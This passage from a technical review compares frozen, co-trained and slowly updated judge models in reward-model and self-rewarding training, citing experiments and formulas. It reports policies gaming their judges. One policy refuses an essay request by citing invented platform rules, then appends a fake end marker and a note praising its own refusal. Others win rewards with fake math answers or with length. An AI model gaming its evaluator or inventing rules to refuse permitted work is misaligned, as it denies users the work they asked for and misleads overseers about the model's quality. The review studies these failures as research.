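*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the one-round step and notes that the reward's effect accumulates relative to the initial policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives a closed form for the same kind of repeated update, starting from a base model. Accumulation makes rare good answers common when the reward is correct, but a flawed judge's errors accumulate in the same way.

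Running $T$ rounds at β is equivalent to one round at β/$T$. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore move the policy as far as a single round at β = 0.01, even though the penalty looks moderate in every round. As $T$ grows, all the probability moves to the answers the judge scores highest among those $\pi_0$ could produce.

Suppose the judge scores a good answer at 0.8 and a persuasive bad one at 1.0. With β = 0.1, each round sets the odds of the bad answer against the good one to the reference policy's odds times $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about 7.4. If the initial odds are 0.02, they rise to about 0.15, 1.1 and 8.1 after one, two and three rounds when the reference policy is refreshed each round. If the reference policy is fixed, they stay at about 0.15 after the first round.

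Adding a third answer shows why the trouble can be hard to notice. Let this one be weak, with a score of 0.5, and let it start out as common as the good answer:

| Rounds, with the reference policy refreshed | Odds of bad to good | Share of good answers | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 84% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 48% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 11% | 0.98 |

The first round is an improvement because the judge is right about the weak answer. The next two rounds undo that improvement, yet the judge's average score keeps rising. With a fixed reference policy, training would stay at the second row permanently.

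The case for freezing the judge is strongest when the reference policy is frozen too. Even then, β has to be large enough, because at β = 0.033 a single round would move the odds to 8.1.

### What binary labels change

Because DPO uses only the order of the scores, the calculation changes a good deal.

In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's wins about 55% of their comparisons. If a frozen judge gives the same scores every time and the bad answer has that 0.2 advantage, the judge will always prefer it. No finite reward gap produces a 100% win rate, so the DPO loss on those pairs keeps falling as the policy's odds of producing the bad answer over the good one grow, whatever the value of β and even if the reference policy never moves. If noise in the judging reduced the win rate to 90%, the implied gap would be log 9, about 2.2. Fitting that gap exactly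 at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

Real runs stay far from this because they stop after a limited number of passes over the pairs, and each pair's weight in the update shrinks as its margin grows. The fixed reference policy still slows changes to the policy, but it no longer guarantees that the odds stay at 0.15.

Sampling has the opposite effect at first. If the policy writes four answers per prompt and about 2% of its answers are bad, about 92% of prompts produce no bad answer, and their pairs do not directly reward the flaw. When a bad answer appears, it gets the highest score and becomes the preferred answer. Once the odds of a bad answer reach 0.15, about 42% of prompts include at least one. A flaw can therefore have little effect for a while and then spread quickly.

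*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues more generally that DPO matches the RLHF solution only under certain conditions. The exponential formula is best read as a guide to what accumulates over rounds, and it can't predict how many rounds a particular run will last.

### Overoptimisation curves

Older experiments found a rise and fall like the one in the table. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human opinion and let it define the true quality of an answer. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against these smaller models, which stayed fixed and were separate from the policies.

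As training went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score under reinforcement learning fitted this curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves turned down later. More training data also helped. Making the policy larger barely changed the divergence at which the score peaked.

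Gao and colleagues found that, at any given divergence from the reference policy, the true score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a fixed reference policy protects against a flawed judge by limiting how far the trained policy moves, not by steering it towards better answers.

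Algorithms like DPO follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to their results, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The policies overoptimised a fixed set of preference labels, even though no judge scored new answers during training.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, combines iterative DPO with a frozen judge and a refreshed reference policy. The judge was Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, and the policy had 7 billion parameters. The first round used existing answers ranked by GPT-4, and the frozen judge labelled the answers for the next two. Without a length penalty, the average answer grew to about four times the base model's length by the third round, with much meaningless repetition. The win rate on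 AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, rose from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 57.6% with the iterative version, but on the harder Arena-Hard it fell from 22.1% to 18.1%. Once the developers had identified the length problem, they could bring answers back to a normal length by adding a penalty, without changing the judge.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting each round from the initial policy with continuing from the latest one. The experiments trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, and retrained a separate, smaller reward model each round on fresh labels from a 7-billion-parameter model used in place of human labellers. The first round's reward model failed badly once the KL divergence passed about 200, and the true score fell below zero. Retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the true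 scores. Restarting gave the most reliable results, while a policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised in round two and did not recover.

In the exact formula, the result of a round depends on the reference policy and not on where training starts. Real training moves the policy only a limited distance each round, so restarting matters too. The experiment is weaker evidence about updating the judge in a self-rewarding loop, because its reward models improved through fresh outside labels, which such a loop doesn't have.

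### Judges that reason before scoring

All these reward models gave a score without written reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring and some did not.

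They then froze the judges and trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They again used gpt-oss-120b for scoring, this time to measure the policies' progress. One of the policies came from the Qwen3 family, like the judges, but the judges were separate models with their own fine-tuning.

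Judges that did not reason reproduced the older curves. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. With the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, no KL penalty tested, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented the collapse.

Policies trained against reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, with slow gains until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and faster gains after that. On their own, these scores would be strong evidence for a well-made frozen judge.

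The answers were useless. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused on the grounds that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then printed a fake end-of-answer marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judging prompt to warn gpt-oss-120b about the trick, but it still gave these answers high marks.

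The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges pairs of answers in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The same policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. The other two policies did worse, so not every run finds such an effective attack. But an 8-billion-parameter policy trained only against a 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to fool much stronger models.

Auditing a judge once doesn't show how it will fail when a policy trains against it. The usual audit measures how often the judge agrees with a trusted evaluator on a set of existing answers. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored about 88 out of 100, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored about 86. Nobody could tell from these scores that training against the first would end in an obvious collapse, while training against the second would produce answers that also fooled the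 trusted evaluator. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, scored 85 and led to the same obvious collapse as the first. The audit used answers from models that had never trained against the judge, and after 1,000 steps the policy's answers were nothing like them.

### Auditing the judge and the policy together

A more useful audit takes the policy into account. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied judges that decide whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Some of these judges accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For a policy to learn such a pattern, it has to produce the pattern and the judge has to accept it. The paper multiplies the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*:

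$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

A pattern earns about $N \hat p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers in the step, $\hat p$ is the share of the initial policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge's false-positive rate is higher for the second.

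Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven separate judges and 14 patterns, in 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the runs. The first pattern to increase sharply had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges with all three random seeds, and the less accurate judge with only one seed.

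All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so when most answers fail, it strongly reinforces any fake that the judge accepts. This reinforcement was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones.

These results support freezing in one respect. The false-positive rates depend on the judge alone, so measurements made before training stay valid only if the judge doesn't change. In the nine later runs where the researchers correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited, exploitation also began within the period they had predicted.

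Known flaws were not always easy to fix. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that blocked the winning pattern, and exploitation came 10 and 20 steps later through another pattern. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern to spread. In several runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first.

The experiment makes exploitation look more common than it might be in an ordinary run. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns during fine-tuning. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. But the audit can also miss exploitation, because it covers only patterns somebody has thought to look for. A list of short fake answers, for example, would not have included the invented platform rules.

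A snapshot judge might have higher exposures than these separate judges. Lyu and colleagues note that the two rates can rise together when a judge accepts a format that the policy favours. This seems likely when a model judges a trained copy of itself, since the habits that shape how it writes may also make it approve of similar writing.

### Frozen judges that held up

The best favourable result so far comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI. Their judge was the company's own model, with about 26 billion parameters. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other language models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps. The judge was again a separate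 model, about 15 times the size of the policy.

A hidden answer key made it possible to compare the reward with the policy's real accuracy at every step. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below that accuracy. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward should have climbed above it. The score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. Random rewards gave only 72.8%, so the judge's information caused most of the gain.

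The developers checked the judge once, on answers from other models, and the results remained valid as the policy changed, as the case for freezing predicts. They held less well on the 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved over 50 steps, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, so the judge's overconfidence seems to come more from the difficulty of the problems than from the policy exploiting the judge.

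Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a single seed for only 100 steps. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the most successful tricks took at least 700 steps to appear. Mathematics also leaves less room for persuasion than essay writing, because the final answer is either right or wrong.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) followed a frozen critic for longer. In the runs that stayed healthy, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Training the policy on the critic's continuous score produced a higher peak in performance than training on the score rounded to right or wrong, but performance then declined, and answer length drifted as the policy exploited a remaining length bias. The rounded score gives the policy less to gain from small biases, and training with it stayed stable.

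The results of Simonds and colleagues matter most for self-rewarding training because their judge was a snapshot of the model being trained. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and used a copy from before that training to mark each answer right or wrong. To make the judge harder to manipulate, they showed it only the final solution, without the policy's explanation.

Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four judging prompts, which differed in how explicitly they told the judge what to check. All four worked early in training. With the three less explicit prompts, the policy then learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and the judge's rewards diverged from the true rewards. With the most explicit prompt, the judge's rewards continued to track the true ones, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when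 a program checked the answers. The judge's weights were identical in all four cases, so freezing cannot explain why one prompt succeeded and the others failed. The researchers had refined the successful prompt by trial and error to reduce false positives, which they could measure because a program can check Countdown solutions.

They also tested calculus problems, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. On a simple set of integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept improving. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, the policy reached 43%, an 8% improvement over the base model and just above GPT-4o's 42%, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think the judge probably held the policy back, since the policy had improved while the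 judge was still the base model. They suggest letting the two improve together.

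## The case for training the judge with the policy

Supporters of a co-trained judge expect training with a frozen judge to plateau, as it did in *J-Zero* and in Simonds and colleagues' experiments, because the policy keeps learning and the judge doesn't.

A frozen judge can still recognise answers that it could not have written, but it is limited by how well it can tell two good answers apart. Suppose it picks the better answer with probability $a$ and every pair counts equally. Out of 100 pairs, $100a$ push the policy the right way and the rest push it the wrong way, so the net effect is that of $100(2a-1)$ correct pairs. That is 60 pairs at $a=0.8$, 20 at 0.6 and none at 0.5. If the policy improves until its answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect, $a$ falls towards one half and the labels become close to random.

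Responses can also reach the top of a frozen judge's scoring scale. Yuan and colleagues' loop drops ties, so a judge that gives every response 5 out of 5 supplies no preference pairs.

A frozen judge also goes out of date, because it learned from answers unlike the ones the policy now writes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem by training critics alongside the agents they advise. A judge that kept learning from the policy's latest answers might learn to catch the invented platform rules that fooled Liu, Yu and colleagues' frozen judges.

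All this assumes that the new judge is more accurate than the old one. In a closed loop nobody adds labels, so it isn't obvious where the extra accuracy would come from.

### A judge that improved as a by-product

Yuan and colleagues' Llama 2 70B models gave the first sign that a judge could improve this way. They tested each model as a judge by counting how often it ordered two human-written answers the same way volunteers had. They tested it as a policy on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

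| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Of the paper's three iterations, only M2 and M3 trained on the model's own labels. Over those two rounds, the judge's error rate on the test pairs fell by about a seventh, from 21.3% to 18.3%, although the added training data included no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, and that this improved its judging because judging is also an instruction-following task.

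Human data improved the judge far more than co-training did. A model fine-tuned only on good answers agreed with the volunteers on 65.1% of pairs, and adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%. When the researchers ran the loop without those examples, co-training did not fix the poor judge, and its scores typically converged on 4 out of 5. That run produced only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next, compared with thousands in the main run, and the policy improved much less.

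The paper also did not include a frozen-judge control, in which M1 would label M2's answers and another model would be trained on those labels and compared with M3. Without this control, nobody can tell how much of the gain from M2 to M3 came from the better judge. A second round of DPO on fresh answers might have produced most of that gain with M1 still judging, since Xu and colleagues had already shown that iterative DPO helps with a fixed reward model.

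The judging test also used a fixed set of human answers, so it couldn't show whether the judge kept up with the policy's new output. The policy's answers more than doubled in length, and evaluators such as GPT-4 tend to favour long ones. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models, which is some reassurance, though length can sway people too. The models improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave open whether the policy can exploit its own judge.

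### Training the judge on its own judgments

This method trains the model to answer, and any improvement in its judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also has the model compare its own judgments and trains it on those comparisons.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the kind of judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had used. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times on the same five-point scale. The researchers then ranked the answers by their average scores.

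To stop answers from growing longer, the method treats close scores as ties. It prefers the shortest answer scoring in the top fraction ρ of the score range and rejects the longest answer scoring in the bottom fraction ρ. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, it prefers the shortest answer above 4.2 and rejects the longest below 3.8. With ρ = 0, it picks purely by score.

Building pairs of judgments takes more work:

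1. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
2. The same model, now acting as a "meta-judge", sees two of the 11 judgments and decides which applies the scoring criteria more accurately. It compares every pair in both orders, up to 110 comparisons per prompt.
3. Wins from the position that the meta-judge favours count for less.
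4. A statistical fit turns the wins into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The judgment with the highest rating becomes the preferred one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one, unless the preferred judgment is too long.

DPO then trains the model on the answer pairs and judgment pairs together, though the researchers used judgment pairs only in the first two rounds. The baseline was ordinary self-rewarding training with the same kind of length control but no judgment pairs. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo and are corrected for length.

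| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with judgment pairs | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Win rate without them | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, with judgment pairs | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Judge's agreement with people, without them | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

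The policy clearly did better with judgment pairs on this benchmark. On the harder Arena-Hard, its final score was 29.1% with them and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with people peaked in round 2 and by round 4 was slightly below its starting level. The paper attributes this to the model's own answers having moved away from the human-written ones in the test. On answers from the original Llama model, GPT-4's agreement with the judge's top and bottom choices rose from 61.7% to 64.5%, but the comparison run reached 64.4% without any judgment pairs. The policy's lead was largest in round 4, two rounds after the judgment pairs had stopped, when the two judges were almost equally good on that measure. The extra training therefore helped the policy, but these measurements don't show that it did so by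 making the judge more accurate.

The meta-judge also deteriorated quickly. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. By then the judge was learning little from these pairs except to score generously, which explains why average scores rose towards the maximum. When the two scores were equal, the meta-judge's preference for the first judgment rose from 48% to 88%. Adding a meta-judge had moved the problem to another co-trained judge, with nothing outside the loop to correct it.

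### How a wrong label comes back

The main objection to co-training is that it trains the judge on its own mistakes as if they were correct. For example, the judge of Wang and colleagues scores an answer by its gain in probability since training began. Suppose it wrongly scores answer A above answer B. DPO then raises A's probability relative to B's. The next judge measures that increase, so it favors A more strongly, regardless of which answer people prefer. A judge that works from a written prompt doesn't score answers directly by the policy's probabilities, but it shares the policy's weights, so training on its errors can still affect its later judgments.

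In their experiments with Llama-3, errors did seem to build up. Average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions rose from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round of plain self-rewarding training, then fell to 80.7%, 79.3%, 75.6% and 68.6% over the next four. Many published loops stop after two or three rounds, which would have been too early to notice the harm here.

Their method, CREAM, makes the model less sure of labels on which successive judges disagree. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to every prompt. $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then mixes each label with its reverse:

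$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ equals $C$, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two answers widens. At $C=0.92$, the minimum is at a reward gap of log(0.92/0.08), about 2.4, and training on a pair with a wider gap narrows it. With this change, accuracy rose to 83.7% by the third round of self-labelling and was still 82.7% after the fifth.

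Wang and colleagues give the average agreement at the start of CREAM's training as 0.39, though another of their tables gives 0.73 for the first two models. At any value below one half, the formula gives more weight to the answer the judge ranked last. Accuracy still rose in that round, so the benefit may come as much from weaker training on doubtful labels as from correct labels.

Agreement between successive judges is also a poor measure of accuracy. By the second round, CREAM's judges ordered about 92% of pairs the same way, yet they ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Two judges that disagree on 8% of pairs and are wrong on 30% must share most of their errors. Wang and colleagues prove that the loop's loss stabilizes, but this can happen even when the labels have settled on wrong answers.

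*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked for disagreement inside a single model instead. A model trained with DPO contains two judges, one that answers a judging prompt and an implicit one that follows Wang and colleagues' scoring rule. In a self-rewarding run with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of new pairs in every round. Two judges with unrelated errors would disagree that often if either were guessing, and the prompted judge probably was, since it got only about 50% right on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

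Their method uses both judges at every training step. When one is more than 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards its verdict, and DPO uses only the pairs on which the two agree. To reduce the prompted judge's quirks, they average its verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the answers. Over three rounds the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and then 24.9%, while plain self-rewarding training produced no net gain. Removing either the extra loss or the agreement filter from the last round lowered the win rate by a little over two points.

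They also ran the plain loop on a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its raw win rate climbed from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0%. The raw win rate alone would have made the co-trained judge appear to be working.

Both groups compared their methods with a fixed judge from outside the loop. Zhou and colleagues used a strong public reward model. Wang and colleagues used another and improved its labels with the benchmarks' correct answers, so their baseline is closer to an upper limit than a fair comparison. The table gives benchmark accuracy for the Llama models after two rounds of DPO and length-controlled win rate for Mistral after three.

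| | Start | Plain co-trained judge | Co-trained judge with agreement check | Fixed outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 10–11% | 10.7% | 24.9% | 15.9% |

The fixed judge beat the plain co-trained one every time, but with the agreement check added, the co-trained judge beat the fixed one for two of the three models. On Llama-2, the least accurate of the three, the check prevented the collapse but could not supply knowledge the model lacked. None of the fixed judges was a snapshot of the policy, so these results don't settle what would happen if a self-rewarding loop kept its first judge.

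### Adding outside information

If a model's internal judges share errors, finding those errors takes information from somewhere else. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, feed it in throughout training. One model plays both "player" and "referee", and each training batch can mix three kinds of data:

- **Reasoning problems:** the model answers a mathematics or coding problem, and a rule checks the result against a known solution.
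- **Ranked answers:** the model scores several existing answers to a question. Its reward is the rank correlation between its ordering and the true one, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. With three answers and one pair in the wrong order, the reward is one third.
- **Open-ended prompts:** the model writes eight answers, scores all eight itself, and trains on those scores with GRPO.

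Only the open-ended prompts use the model's own verdicts as rewards. Training leaves these prompts out for the first 100 steps, so the model learns to judge before it has to rely on its verdicts. Training on ranked answers from five public preference datasets keeps correcting the judge as the policy changes.

Lu and colleagues compared this with a separate judge that they trained on the same preference data and then froze. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the unified model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and the model with the frozen judge scored 42.2. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the scores were 16.5 and 12.1. The AIME gap is hard to attribute to a better reward, because both systems used answer keys to compute rewards for mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that practice at judging may have improved the model's reasoning, but that benefit would come from sharing weights,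 not from replacing a stale judge. With Qwen3-8B, the model with the frozen judge scored slightly higher on AIME, 22.5 to 21.3, and lower on AlpacaEval.

The paper's tests of the judge are more informative. On RewardBench, the frozen judge scored 83.6. A unified model trained on ranked answers and reasoning problems scored 85.2, although that run included no self-judged prompts and its AlpacaEval score was only 31.4. A mix of ranked answers and self-judged prompts reached 84.7. With reasoning problems and self-judged prompts but no ranked answers, the judge scored 62.4, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. Co-training produced a good judge only when the data included people's preferences or other outside rankings. The paper doesn't include a control that froze the unified model's own judge after step 100, which would have shown whether the later updates mattered.

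*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between updating a policy and a judge. The policy is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the judge is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that others had trained on preference data. The judge ranks the policy's answers, and the policy is trained on those rankings with DPO. The old and new policies then answer a fresh set of prompts, and the judge learns to prefer the new policy's answers, on the assumption that they are better. This step uses no new outside labels, but each judge update restarts from the original reward model, which should keep errors from accumulating in the judge's weights.

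With a fixed judge, iterative DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 33.6%, 43.4% and 47.2% over three rounds. Mutual-Taught reached 38.4% and 54.1% in two rounds, with a third less policy data. It was already 4.8 points ahead in the first round, which used the original judge, so that part of the lead didn't come from updating the judge. Its higher learning rate or its way of choosing checkpoints could account for it. But the lead grew to 10.7 points in the second round, after the judge's first update.

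In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues used the original reward model and its two successors to train a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for one round each. The win rate was 42.0% with the original and 45.5% and 46.8% with the successors. Only the judge differed, so this is the best evidence in these papers that updating a judge without new labels can make it more useful. The reward model's average score on RewardBench also rose with updating, from 84.7 to 87.0, and nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions.

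The weak point is the assumption that newer answers are better. The new policy was trained to score well with the old judge, so if it learned a trick that the old judge overrates, its answers will contain that trick. Shi and colleagues filter out a pair only when the old judge clearly prefers the older answer. Answers with the trick pass this filter because the old judge scores them highly, and the new judge then learns the trick as a mark of quality. When they spread the policy's training over four shorter rounds, the win rate rose to 44.9% in the third and fell to 40.3% in the fourth. The decline was caught by a rule that stopped training when the best new checkpoint beat the previous policy less than 60% of the time, according to the judge.

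Other systems tie the judge to outcomes that a program can check. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reads a web page's code and predicts which of the user's requirements it meets, and browser tests show whether the prediction was right. Training also rewards the critic for advice that improves pages, but only after it has learned to diagnose them. The critic in *No More Stale Feedback* sees the task's official score before it comments, so it doesn't have to judge whether the agent succeeded.

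Developers of large models have also kept training the judge as the policy improves. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that acts as its own critic, ranking its answers to open-ended prompts against written criteria. During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable results, in the hope that accuracy on those problems would carry over to questions without a right answer. For DeepSeekMath-V2, also from 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier of mathematical proofs on scores from human experts, and a second model to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. As the proof-writing model improved, its harder proofs became new training material for the verifier. Experts labeled proofs until the last rounds, when repeated checks by the models replaced their labels.

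## The case for updating the judge slowly

A co-trained judge can start rewarding a new mistake in the policy at the next update, while a frozen judge's labels never improve as the policy learns. Updating the judge slowly is meant to avoid both problems. Because the judge lags well behind the policy, the policy's latest mistake has little effect on it, but over a few hundred updates it still takes in what the policy has learned.

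*Co-rewarding* gives an example of such a mistake. The task was to reduce a nested fraction to lowest terms and add its numerator and denominator. A model that had trained on votes among its own current answers correctly reached 109/33, added the two numbers to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. A final answer of 0 is rewarded whenever most of the sampled answers are also 0, whatever the question. An older copy of the model would still answer 142. If the votes come from the older copy, answering 0 gets no reward until that copy has started doing it too.

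The copy also has to improve, or it would be no better than a frozen judge. Suppose the model gives the right answer to some question 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 35% of the time, so the vote usually goes to the wrong one. Training on other questions might change these figures to 40% and 30%, so that the vote is usually right. A frozen judge would still reward the wrong answer for the whole run, whereas a slowly updated judge would switch to the right answer some time after the policy does.

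### How far behind the judge runs

At each step, a moving-average judge keeps a fraction $w$ of its old weights ($1-\alpha$ in the earlier notation) and takes the rest from the policy. The policy from $j$ steps ago makes up a share $(1-w)w^j$ of the judge, and the average age of the mixture is $w/(1-w)$ steps. The judge therefore averages over about 100 steps at $w=0.99$ and about 10,000 at $w=0.9999$. If the policy's weights moved steadily in one direction, a judge with $w=0.99$ would match the policy from about 100 steps earlier.

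| Weight on the old judge | Average age | Replaced after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 100 steps | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.995 | about 200 steps | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 steps | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A judge with $w=0.99$ absorbs at most a tenth of a policy change that disappears within ten steps, but nearly all of one that lasts 300 steps. The delay filters out brief changes and lets lasting ones through, whether they are improvements or mistakes. It protects the judge from a mistake only if something corrects the policy before the judge absorbs much of the change.

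These are shares of the weights, and verdicts may not change in proportion. A vote flips when one answer overtakes another, so a small change in weights can reverse some labels and leave the rest unchanged.

### A slow teacher on mathematics problems

The most direct test of a slowly updated judge is Co-rewarding-II, one of three methods in *Co-rewarding*. For each question, a moving-average teacher generates eight answers, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. The policy also generates eight answers, each of which receives a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the policy.

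The weight on the old teacher rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and then slows down. On the DAPO-14k training set, the English part of DAPO, the runs lasted 300 to 330 steps. An average over 10,000 steps barely moves in that time, so the teacher is nearly frozen by the end. Adding up the schedule over 330 steps, the last 100 steps replace only about 8% of the teacher's weights. The finished teacher is about 19% initial model, 54% policies from the first half of the run and 27% policies from the second half. (The formula as printed ends at a weight of exactly 1, which would stop the teacher completely, but this changes the shares by only about a percentage point.)

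Co-rewarding-II therefore tests a teacher that changes early and then almost stops changing. In a run ten times as long, the same schedule would replace about 96% of the teacher in the second half, and lasting mistakes would have far more time to reach it.

The researchers compared rewards from four sources: this teacher, a frozen teacher, votes from the current policy, and an answer key. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on DAPO-14k with each. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AMC is an American math competition.

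| | Slow teacher | Frozen teacher | Current policy votes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | 94.01 | 88.40 | 91.66 | 87.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 54.37 | 51.66 | 50.00 | 61.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.62 | 76.72 | 70.96 | 78.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 49.8 | 45.0 | 42.8 | 49.4 |
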